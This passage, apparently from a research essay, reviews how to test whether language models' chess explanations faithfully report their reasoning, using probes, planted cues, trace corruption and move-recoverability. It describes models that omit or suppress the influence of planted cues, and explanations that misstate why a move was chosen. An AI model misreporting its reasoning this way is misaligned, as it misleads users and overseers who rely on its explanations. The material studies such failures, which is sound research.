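- Reformatting describes a position in ordinary prose instead of FEN.

The table gives the average difference between the two scores.

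| Model | Rotated | Mirrored | Recolored | Reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 196 | 199 | 62 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 95 | 368 | 36 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 235 | 254 | 121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 747 | 777 | 261 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 181 | 217 | 48 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 517 | 786 | 476 |

GPT-5.1 agreed with Stockfish on the original positions more than any other model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its scores changed the most under rotation. Song and colleagues conclude that it memorized common patterns of FEN text and did not learn the geometry of the board. That is possible, but the averages don't establish it, because models sometimes give enormous scores to positions they evaluate as won. A single pair of scores that differ by 38,500 centipawns adds 77 centipawns to the average difference across 500 pairs.

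The researchers give an example of such a pair, in which White can capture Black's queen with a pawn. Gemini scored the position at +8,500 and the recolored version at −30,000. By the researchers' own rule, the score should change sign, because Black is winning in the recolored version. Gemini therefore had the right winner both times and was inconsistent only about the size of the advantage, but the researchers call the change a collapse from victory to defeat. If the averages treat signs the same way, the recolored column exaggerates the inconsistency.

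Some of the versions may not be equivalent either. Recoloring preserves a position's value only if the rows are also reversed, since otherwise the pawns would advance toward the wrong end. The written procedure doesn't mention this step. Mirroring gives an equivalent position only when neither side can still castle, because it puts the king on a square from which the standard rules don't allow castling.

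The test also compares judgments of who is winning rather than facts about the board. If a model's score changes after rotation, the model may have misread the rotated board, or it may have read the board correctly but judged it using patterns it learned for particular squares. Asking the model where the pieces are in both versions would show which happened. Asking it to score the same position twice would show how much its scores vary by chance.

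A simpler test in the same study used 500 impossible positions, with errors such as a missing king or a pawn on the first row. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to evaluate 96.0% of them, and DeepSeek Chat refused 44.2%. A model that evaluates a board with no king has either misread the board or detected the error and answered anyway.

### How a probe reads the board

Before researchers looked inside such networks, they inferred what a model tracks from the moves it predicts. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on sequences of chess moves. The models learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, which suggested that they kept track of the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues investigated how a network might store the board's state.

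Their main tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations. In chess, each square has 13 possible contents: six kinds of white piece, six kinds of black piece, or nothing. Let h be the list of d activations at some layer for the latest token. A linear probe gives square s a probability for each content c:

p(c | s, h) = exp(w_{s,c} · h + b_{s,c}) / Σ_k exp(w_{s,k} · h + b_{s,k}), with k running over the 13 contents.

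Here w_{s,c} is a list of d weights, one per activation, and b_{s,c} is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and picks the content with the highest total. To train it, researchers run the network on many games, record the activations, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the probe gives high probability to the true contents. They then test the probe on positions it hasn't seen.

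Accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because most squares are often empty. In the example endgame, a probe that always answered "empty" would be right for 54 of the 64 squares, or 84%, without using the model's activations.

Li and colleagues studied Othello, a game with simpler rules in which players place discs and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. They trained a model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. Each game was a list of moves, with one token naming the square for each move, and the training data included no boards or rules. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether the model had memorized games, the researchers trained another version on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible first moves. This version's error rate on the full range of games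 was only 0.02%.

The probes classified each square as black, white or empty, and the researchers repeated the test on an untrained network with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, with one extra layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so even the untrained network preserves some information about the moves. Only the nonlinear probe on the trained network recovered nearly the whole board. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that linear probes also work well if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing,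 because the researcher may have chosen the wrong categories.

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network uses the encoded board. They chose one square, such as a white disc on e6, and changed the activations until the probe read it as black:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here x is the list of activations, B′ is the altered board, L measures how far the probe's reading p(x) is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers repeated the edit at successive layers because later layers would otherwise restore part of the old board from unedited activations. Flipping one disc changes which moves are legal. The network's predictions shifted toward the moves legal on the altered board, which shows that the encoded board helps cause the predictions.

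Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended this work to a model trained to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Linear probes recovered the board position from the model's activations and, as before, editing the encoded board could change the model's moves. The activations also contained an estimate of the players' strength.

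### Encoded beliefs and stated ones

Othello-GPT can't answer questions about what is on a square, because its vocabulary consists only of moves. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied models that can answer in words. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, they compared what probes read from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with the models' text output.

All three games involve something hidden. In the first and simplest, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the model has to infer how often its opponent plays each. The second is a three-player poker game with a deck of 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. In the third, The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them doesn't know, and the others try to identify that player.

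The researchers trained linear probes on activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. For the verbal reports, they gave the model the same game and asked it directly, for example for its opponent's probabilities. They scored those probabilities by total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|,

so if the opponent plays A 70% of the time and the model says 50%, the distance is 0.2. Two baselines ignored the activations: a random guess, and the most common or average value in the training data.

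| What the model has to infer | More accurate source |
|---|---|
| The opponent's mix of actions | Probe |
| The equilibrium strategies, which neither player can improve on alone | Probe |
| An opponent's card | Probe |
| Who the chameleon is | Probe |
| The secret word | Verbal report |

The probes beat the verbal reports on four of the five targets, and some verbal reports were barely better than the baseline. The secret word was the exception, probably because Sobotka and colleagues could not train an ordinary linear probe for it. They used a weaker method instead, comparing the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words.

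Probes can also reveal errors in a model's encoded beliefs. When the opponent could be one of two types, probes on the larger models identified the type in more than 75% of cases if that took one step of inference, but in less than 65% if it took two. The encoded beliefs also responded less accurately to new evidence as play went on. By round 10 of the two-action game, the correlation between the changes in belief and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value.

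The comparison between probes and verbal answers is not entirely fair. The probes for the two-action game were trained on about 2,600 games labeled with the correct answers, while the models answered without such training. If a model always overestimated an opponent's card by three, a probe could learn to subtract three, although nothing in the model makes that correction. Training a similar correction on the verbal answers would make the comparison fairer. The prompts also required the models to give only the answer, without reasoning first.

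These beliefs also differ from facts about a chessboard, because a player can only estimate an opponent's card from the betting but can work out a rook's square exactly from the moves. The study shows that what a model says can be less accurate than what its activations encode, but not how often this happens with facts that aren't hidden.

### Does a successful probe show that the model misreported?

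Suppose a probe reads the rook on e7 from the model's activations as it writes the false sentence about White's rook capturing on a1. To conclude that the sentence misreports what the model knew, we need separate support for saying that the activations contain the fact, that the model therefore knew it, and that the sentence therefore misreports that knowledge.

The probe, rather than the model, may have computed the fact. The activations could preserve little more than the list of moves, and a powerful enough classifier could learn to reconstruct the board from that list. Even a linear probe for chess has about 426,000 weights (64 × 13 × 512) if it reads 512 activations per token, the number in Othello-GPT.

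One control is to run the probe on an untrained network. The network receives the same moves, so a probe that worked out the position by itself should succeed there too. On Othello, the nonlinear probe's error rate was 25.4% at best on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one, so training must have organized the information. As a different control, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe only on the opponent's mix of actions, which can be estimated roughly by counting. It stayed near chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the models themselves had done a substantial part of that inference.

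These controls measure averages, which do not by themselves establish that a model misreported the board in a particular sentence. An error rate of 1.7% per square still means about one wrong square per board. If a model's text and the probe rarely disagree, the probe could be wrong in many of those cases. Othello-GPT had to construct its board from moves, but a chess prompt often gives the position directly in a FEN line, so a probe that finds the rook on e1 may show only that the network kept a copy of its input.

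A model may compute a fact without using it in what it writes. Researchers test for this by editing the activations, and in Othello such edits changed the moves the model predicted. The effect was weaker in Sobotka and colleagues' games. They pushed the activations toward a different belief and checked whether the model's actions shifted toward those it chose when that belief was true. In the two-action game, this happened in around 70% of trials (chance is 50%). Results were near chance for gpt-oss in poker and for the secret word in The Chameleon.

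A weak effect is hard to interpret because the model may not use the belief, or the probe may have found only part of a representation that the model does use. Sobotka and colleagues therefore add a test without edits. In the two-action game, they calculate the best action given the belief the probe reads, and compare its expected payoff with that of the model's choices. Acting on the belief would have had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice.

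This is good evidence that models fail to use information they have, though some of the shortfall is unrelated to beliefs. The payoffs are independent random numbers, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that picks the worse action there has failed to compare payoffs stated in the prompt. The models also favored the action labeled A, even when B was better. The gap may be smaller in stronger models. GPT-5.4 mini's activations aren't public, so the researchers used its stated beliefs instead, and the gap largely closed in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

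If a model can fail to use an encoded fact when it acts, it can also fail to use one when it writes. The false sentence about a1 would then result from a failure to retrieve the rook's square. This would be misreporting only in the sense that the text doesn't match what the activations encode. Showing that the model had the fact available for its sentence and wrote something else requires evidence that the process writing the sentence uses the encoded square.

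Othello-GPT and models that only continue records of chess games write no explanations, so they can't show whether a model's explanations draw on its internal representation of the board. Results from these models do show that a network can build such a representation and use it to predict moves. A general-purpose model that writes commentary is trained differently, on a much wider range of text, and it may use its representation of the board to choose moves but not to explain them.

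A direct test would use a model that writes commentary. Researchers would train a probe on its activations, find sentences that contradict the probe's reading, and edit the encoded square as the model generates them. Suppose they change the rook's encoded square from e7 to e1. If the claim about capturing on a1 then becomes more likely, the prose depends to some degree on the encoded position, and the original error needs another explanation, such as a learned phrasing that outweighed the encoded position. If the edit changes the model's next move but not its sentence, the explanation did not depend on the encoded position that guided the move.

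## Consistency: whether the explanation supports the move and reports why it was chosen

Editing a model's activations requires access to its network, which the developers of many commercial models don't give. In most tests of process faithfulness, researchers therefore change something the model reads, such as the prompt or its own reasoning trace, and check whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly.

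### Planting a cue in the prompt

Suppose a model plays Re7 when its prompt contains only the example endgame. A researcher adds "A grandmaster suggests Re8" to the prompt, and the model switches to Re8. The suggestion probably caused the switch, so an explanation that mentions only the trapped king probably omits part of why the model chose Re8.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They slipped cues into multiple-choice questions, for instance by attributing an answer to an expert. The models' answers moved toward the suggested option, but their reasoning traces gave other grounds and never mentioned the cue. Later studies count only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer:

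acknowledgment rate = (switches whose trace mentions the cue) / (all switches to the suggested answer).

In 2025, Yanda Chen and others reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models were trained to reason at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that such models still mention cues significantly more often than models without this training.

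Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a suggestion from the user in 53.9% of cases, but pressure to stay consistent with an earlier answer in only 35.5%. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often use a bare answer without mentioning it, but are more likely to mention a hint in the form of an equation. By analogy, a chess model might be more likely to mention a suggested line of play than a suggested move.

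These rates depend on the method used to decide whether a trace mentions the cue. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance (kappa of 0.06). Small differences between studies are therefore weak evidence that the true rates differ.

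Users of a chess program would probably read the final explanation rather than the trace. In a keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the cue, but only 28.6% of final answers did, and concluded that models recognize the cue's influence and suppress it. That conclusion is too strong, because final answers are usually short summaries that omit most of the trace. Still, the gap shows that even when a trace honestly reports the cue's influence, the final explanation may not.

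A failed cue test is more informative than a passed one. An explanation that omits a cue that changed the answer is at least incomplete, but one that mentions the cue can still invent the rest, as in "A grandmaster suggests Re8, and it also wins the knight on e8." Results are harder to interpret when the cue points to the right answer. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. When the hint was helpful, the model may have checked it, found a sound argument for it and reported that argument.

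### Leaving something out or misreporting it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any short text leaves out most of what happens in a large network. In their experiments with three small models, the test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those traces, such as replacing the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings it changed in more than 20% of cases, so some traces that never mentioned the cue still affected the answer.

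Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's suggestion, this chance rose to almost 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it at k = 16. They take the rise as a sign that the model uses the suggestion every time but only sometimes writes it down. The measure can't show this, because it rises with k for any model that ever mentions the cue. A model that mentioned it at random in one trace out of ten would reach 1 − 0.9^16, or 0.81, at k = 16. Also, a user normally reads only one explanation.

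Their other argument is stronger. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the suggested answer after reading question x and trace c. Let x_h be the question with the cue, and c_h the trace the model writes for it. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is measured by adding the cue while keeping the old trace, and the indirect effect by giving the model the new trace without the cue. When the cue was the professor's suggestion, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three models and all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor.

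In the chess example, the grandmaster's suggestion could lead the model to examine Re8 first, and the analysis it then writes could make it more likely to choose Re8. That analysis would be part of the process that led to the move, but the reader still couldn't learn from it why the model examined Re8 first. The automatic judge in this study was also poor at detecting mentions of the cue. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the cue did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The researchers repeated the dots test and one other on traces that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

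A cue can influence a trace in other ways. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes a cue that makes the model accept an obviously bad argument from one that slightly biases many sentences. In the second case, a reader looking for a false sentence might find none. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can stop the trace at different points, have the model continue it many times, and see where the answers start to shift.

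### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The other classic design changes the trace instead of the prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those who own one own at least four televisions. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written steps therefore influenced the answer to this question.

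They also cut traces short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. On algebra problems, the model's answers with the full trace and with no trace differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the larger one, perhaps because the larger one could often answer without a trace.

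If cutting the trace makes no difference, the answer was probably fixed before the model wrote the trace. Lanham and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the trace unfaithful. A model might find the checkmate on e8 at once and then correctly write down what it found. They also tested whether traces help models in ways a reader can't see. Replacing a trace with dots of the same length didn't improve accuracy over having no trace, and rewording it left accuracy almost unchanged. So the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from extra computing time or from information hidden in the choice of words.

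Newer studies also find that how much the answer depends on the trace varies with the difficulty of the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, put an error into one step of the trace and had the model continue from there. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Because the kinds of error differed between these sets, they also compared the same kind of error across tasks. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic.

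Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks and follows it on hard ones. But a model that reaches the right answer despite an error in its reasoning may have either ignored the faulty step or noticed the error and corrected it. Their automatic judge could not distinguish these cases reliably. Depending on its instructions, it classified between 4.0% and 89.2% of the right answers as ignoring the step. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them and found less self-correction than the judge did in its main setting.

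Editing a written step may also have effects that the original sentence did not. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of invented facts to look up, in which changing one step should lead to a particular new answer. Editing the step's text produced that answer in 88.2% of cases, while replacing only its activations produced it in 76.9%. The researchers conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its written steps. Part of the gap may come from the replacement method, though, since even replacing the activations of the original fact in the prompt produced the expected answer only 83% of the time.

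*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b to find when the final answer first appears in the activations. On easy recall questions, it appeared long before a reader of the trace could tell what the answer would be. On hard science questions, the trace looked more like real reasoning. When the models changed direction in the text, the probes usually showed a large shift too, so those passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

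If this pattern holds in chess, which none of these studies used, a written explanation of an obvious checkmate is likely to come after the decision, while a long calculation in a difficult endgame is more likely to influence it. Corruption tests don't apply to explanations written after the move.

### Recovering the move from its explanation

Parfenova tests the explanation itself. She removes the move from the text, gives the rest to a second model along with the position, and asks which move the text explains. This second model is the decoder, and

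move recoverability = (correctly inferred moves) / (explanations).

The 200 positions are endgame puzzles from Lichess with ratings between 500 and 2000. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini solved each puzzle three times, with a brief explanation, a calculation or an explanation for a student. Parfenova defined four levels of masking:

| Mask | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Light | The explained move and obvious move labels |
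| Strict | Also other strings that look like moves in SAN or UCI |
| Coordinates | References to squares |
| Maximal | Moves, squares, pieces named with their squares, words about promotion, and direct descriptions of the move |

Under the maximal mask, a correct explanation in the example endgame might read, "This is checkmate, because the rook attacks the king along the top row and the pawns block its escape." Anyone who can read the board could still identify the move as Re8.

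Most of the results use the strict mask, which leaves in words such as "promotion". A program checked 60 masked explanations for leftover hints. It found hints in 56.7% of the explanations under each of the first three masks, and in none under the maximal mask.

Parfenova compared the decoder's guesses with both the move GPT-4.1-mini had given and the puzzle's reference move. The table shows how often the decoder's first guess matched each move when GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder. The last column gives the share of all 200 puzzles in which GPT-4.1-mini had found the reference move.

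| Style | Own move recovered | Reference move recovered | Own move was the reference move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.398 | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Calculation | 0.379 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Teaching | 0.391 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Calculations were more than three times as long as brief explanations, at 146 words against 44, but no easier to decode.

Parfenova concludes that explanations convey the model's own move much better than the correct one. This gap was almost inevitable because GPT-4.1-mini rarely found the reference move. As the last column shows, a decoder that recovered the model's move every time would have named the reference move in only 7% to 10% of cases. An explanation that supports a wrong move should score low on the reference move, so a low score there doesn't count against consistency.

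The figure of about 0.39 for the model's own move also needs a baseline. GPT-4.1-mini was decoding its own explanations, and it might have chosen the same move again without reading them. Parfenova doesn't report how often it chooses the same move when given only the position. When other models decoded the same masked texts, the rate fell to between 0.067 and 0.077 for Llama-3.3-70B and between 0.057 and 0.097 for Qwen3-32B. Either these models are much worse at decoding, or much of the original score came from GPT-4.1-mini choosing the same move again regardless of the explanation.

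### Six controls and the effect of leakage

Parfenova did measure baselines for these two decoders. On 50 of the puzzles, with all three styles of explanation, she varied what the decoder received. The table shows how often the decoder's first guess was GPT-4.1-mini's move.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Explanation only | 0.000 | 0.000 |
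| Position and explanation, strict mask | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| Position and explanation, maximal mask | 0.073 | 0.027 |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 0.680 | 0.737 |

The large effect in the last row is leakage, since a decoder can simply copy the move if the text contains "e1e8". Copying also explains why the unmasked text helped the decoders much less with the reference move, which they named in 11.3% of cases.

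With the strict mask, Llama recovered the move for about 11 of 150 explanations, compared with 7 from the position alone. For Qwen, the numbers were 3 and 1. These gains are too small to rule out chance. Llama also recovered the reference move 8 times with the explanations, up from none, so its small gain wasn't specific to the move GPT-4.1-mini had given.

The decoders also had trouble with the task. With the strict mask, only 44% of Llama's outputs contained a readable move, and Parfenova counted the rest as failures. In the run on all 200 puzzles, Llama returned a readable move almost every time with the same mask, so the two set-ups must have differed. The controls clearly show that unmasked text reveals the move, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the masked explanations contained good reasons, because these decoders might have missed them.

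In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase and colleagues tested for leakage by checking whether a reader could name the answer from the explanation alone. They calculated how much explanations improved the reader's predictions, separately for those that leaked the answer and those that didn't, and gave both groups equal weight. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that this adjustment can fail if leakage is very common. Leakage would be very common in chess, where an ordinary explanation names its move, so masking the move is a sensible alternative. Hase and colleagues add that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, and a chess student would want an explanation that names the move.

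### An explanation from the wrong puzzle

A decoder names one move, which doesn't show how it regards the others. Parfenova therefore had Qwen2.5-32B score every legal move in the same 50 puzzles. The prompt gave the position, in some cases an explanation, and the words "Best move in UCI:". A move's score was the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens t_1, t_2 and so on:

score(move) = Σ_i log p(t_i | prompt, t_1, …, t_{i−1}).

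In the example endgame, this would rank twenty moves, so a researcher could see where e1e8 placed. The table gives the results for the brief, calculation and teaching styles, in that order.

| What the prompt contained | Reference move in the top three | GPT-4.1-mini's move ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.42, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Position and explanation, maximal mask | 0.36, 0.42, 0.36 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.14 |
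| Position and unmasked explanation | 0.36, 0.38, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.26, 0.22, 0.30 | 0.06, 0.04, 0.08 |

The unmasked explanations again moved GPT-4.1-mini's choice to the top of the ranking. The scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 are probably about as high as they could be, because the ranking includes only legal moves, and only 53.5%, 41.5% and 58.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers on the full set of puzzles were legal. Qwen seems to have adopted nearly every legal move named in the explanations.

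The last row shows that an irrelevant explanation can make a model worse at recognizing the right move. An explanation from a different puzzle pushed the reference move out of the top three in a net 8 of 50 puzzles for the brief style and 9 for calculations, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. For the teaching style, the net was 3 puzzles, which is no more than the difference between the baselines in the first row.

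The extra text alone doesn't account for this, because a masked explanation of the right puzzle had little effect. But the borrowed explanations may still have contained their own moves and squares. If so, this notation, rather than the reasoning, may have drawn Qwen toward similar-looking moves. Giving Qwen borrowed explanations with the maximal mask would show whether it did.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found a similar effect outside chess. They inserted reasoning about one question into a model's trace for another, such as a passage on photosynthesis in the trace for an algebra problem. When asked, the models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, could usually tell that such a passage was irrelevant, but when it appeared in their own trace, they tended to continue it, and their accuracy dropped sharply.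 Larger models coped worse than smaller ones with short irrelevant passages.

Both results show that explanatory text can change a model's preferences, but because Qwen did the scoring, they don't show whether GPT-4.1-mini's explanations influenced its own moves.

### Words that make a move easier to guess

Parfenova also checked whether an explanation used the vocabulary expected for the type of endgame, such as "passed pawn" and "promotion" in pawn endings.

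| Endgame | Expected terms | Explanations | Own move recovered | Reference move found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | Absent | 27 | 0.259 | 0.111 |
| Pawn | Present | 93 | 0.548 | 0.140 |
| Rook | Absent | 35 | 0.400 | 0.143 |
| Rook | Present | 130 | 0.520 | 0.092 |

In pawn endings, recovery doubled when the expected terms were present, but accuracy hardly changed. Parfenova takes this as evidence that a model can recall a familiar idea and attach it to the wrong move. That is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation for the rise in recovery. The strict mask leaves the word "promotion" in the text, and in a pawn ending that word alone suggests a pawn push to the decoder. The groups without the terms are also small. When Parfenova controlled for other features of the explanations and puzzles, the link between expected terms and recovery was no longer distinguishable from zero.

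In a small pilot with six puzzles from a book, GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong reason for a correct move. It found the right pawn move in a study where White can only draw, but wrote that the move began a winning plan. The model presented one confident plan, while people solving the same kind of puzzle aloud proposed moves, worked out the replies and rejected some of the moves. Terms such as "if" and "because" appeared about five times per 100 words in the human speech before the solution, and about once in the model's calculations. The comparison involves only a few people and is between speech and writing. Still, an explanation that mentions no rejected moves gives little information about how the move was chosen.

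### Does a faithful explanation have to reveal the move?

Parfenova treats recoverability as indirect evidence of faithfulness, not as a measurement of the model's internal process. The premise is that if an explanation faithfully conveys what decided a move, a reader should be able to work out the move from it. This premise fails in several ways.

Some faithful explanations don't single out a move. For example, a model might pick at random among a rook's seven moves along an open file, play Re8, and explain that "The rook stands on an open file." Even a perfect decoder would have only a one in seven chance of naming Re8 from that explanation. Parfenova's test would penalize the explanation for being vague, although the model's reason for the move was no more specific.

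Masking can also remove the real reason. A model that followed a hint might truthfully write, "I played Re8 because the prompt said a grandmaster suggests it." Once the move is deleted, nothing in this sentence identifies Re8, so a faithful explanation would score zero unless the decoder found the move without help. In a pawn ending, the maximal mask deletes every mention of promotion, which is often the reason for the move.

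The score also depends on the decoder. A weak decoder may not find the checkmate even after reading that there is one along the top row. A strong decoder would find Re8 from the board alone, so even a perfect explanation couldn't help it. Comparing the result with the position alone, as Parfenova does, is therefore essential, but it works only for decoders of moderate strength or for moves that a strong player wouldn't expect.

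Finally, an explanation can pass a recoverability test without being faithful. A program given only the finished move could write a description that fits no other move, and decoders would recover the move every time. The description need not even contain a reason. "The rook goes to the far end of its file" identifies Re8 but doesn't support it, so recoverability isn't quite a test of consistency either. Bhaskar and colleagues think an explanation should support its move by analyzing the alternatives, since naming a good move doesn't show why it is better than the others.

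Parfenova's figures for masked text are weak evidence either way because they come from small samples and from models that were bad at chess. GPT-4.1-mini gave a legal move in about half of its answers. A model as strong as GPT-5.6-Sol would usually choose the reference move itself, so comparing the two moves would reveal little. The method should still be useful for newer models, especially the comparison of masked, unmasked and borrowed explanations with the position alone.

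### Predicting what the model would do elsewhere

A rival premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on it. An observer, which is another language model, sees a question and the model's answer and predicts its answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. Their measure is

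gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A gain of 100% means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0% means they didn't help. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as health and income, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation gave a preference for not intervening as the reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve into the men.

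The method has the advantage of needing no planted cue, since Mayne and colleagues expect cue tests to become less useful as models get harder to sway. Its weakness is that the result depends on the observer who makes the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes this kind of test as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer must be a person or a language model. An explanation may therefore contain the right information and still fail because the observer can't use it.

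Researchers can also test an explanation by changing what it cites. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this for behavior that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating model proposed that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. With the names changed to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The paper also cites a warning by other researchers about planted cues. Their method for improving explanations gained 35 percentage points in tests with such cues but only 2 on more general questions.

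Parfenova tried a simple version in chess by moving one king or pawn in 25 puzzles. Mistral-7B gave a different move in 96% of the altered positions, and its most probable move changed in all of them. Its explanations also changed, with an average text similarity of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model therefore wasn't repeating the same explanation for every position, but these results don't show that its moves changed for the reasons it gave, because a model that reacted to any change in the FEN line would produce the same numbers.

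Choosing the shift according to the explanation would make the test more informative. Suppose a model plays Re8 and writes that Black's king has no escape. Moving Black's h-pawn to h6 opens an escape square on h7, so the stated reason no longer holds. Moving White's g-pawn to g3 changes the FEN line about as much, but Re8 is still checkmate. If the explanation is faithful, the model should be much more likely to drop Re8 after the first shift than after the second.

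Even that result could have another cause. A strong model tends to play checkmate when there is one, whatever it writes, so any correct explanation would predict its moves in both positions. To address the same problem, Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with those other models wrote for the same answers. A model's own explanations predicted its behavior better, even when the other models were stronger. In chess, the same comparison would show whether a model's explanation of Re8 contains anything about that model that a good annotator couldn't have written.

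## Correct answers reached through false or irrelevant reasoning

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward for correct answers and ignore the text that comes before the answer. A model that plays Re8 therefore earns the full reward whether its trace describes the trapped king or an imaginary knight on e8. If true reasoning leads to right answers more often than false reasoning does, the reward would still favor true reasoning indirectly, and a right answer would be a sign of a valid trace, with every step correct. Testing this requires checking every step. No program can check every sentence of ordinary chess prose, so some researchers use mazes instead, where a program can both write the reasoning and check it.

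### Turning a maze search into text

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell is either free or a wall, and the answer is a series of steps from the start to the goal.

The reasoning comes from A* ("A star"), a standard method for finding a shortest path. For each cell n that it reaches, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

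where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest f to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list. When it closes the goal, it follows the path back to the start.

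In this small maze, S is the start, G the goal and # a wall.

```
2  . . G
1  S # .
0  . . .
   0 1 2
```

A* can print a line each time it adds a cell to the open list ("create") or moves one to the closed list ("close"). Each line gives the cell's column and row, followed by g and h.

| Log | What A* does |
|---|---|
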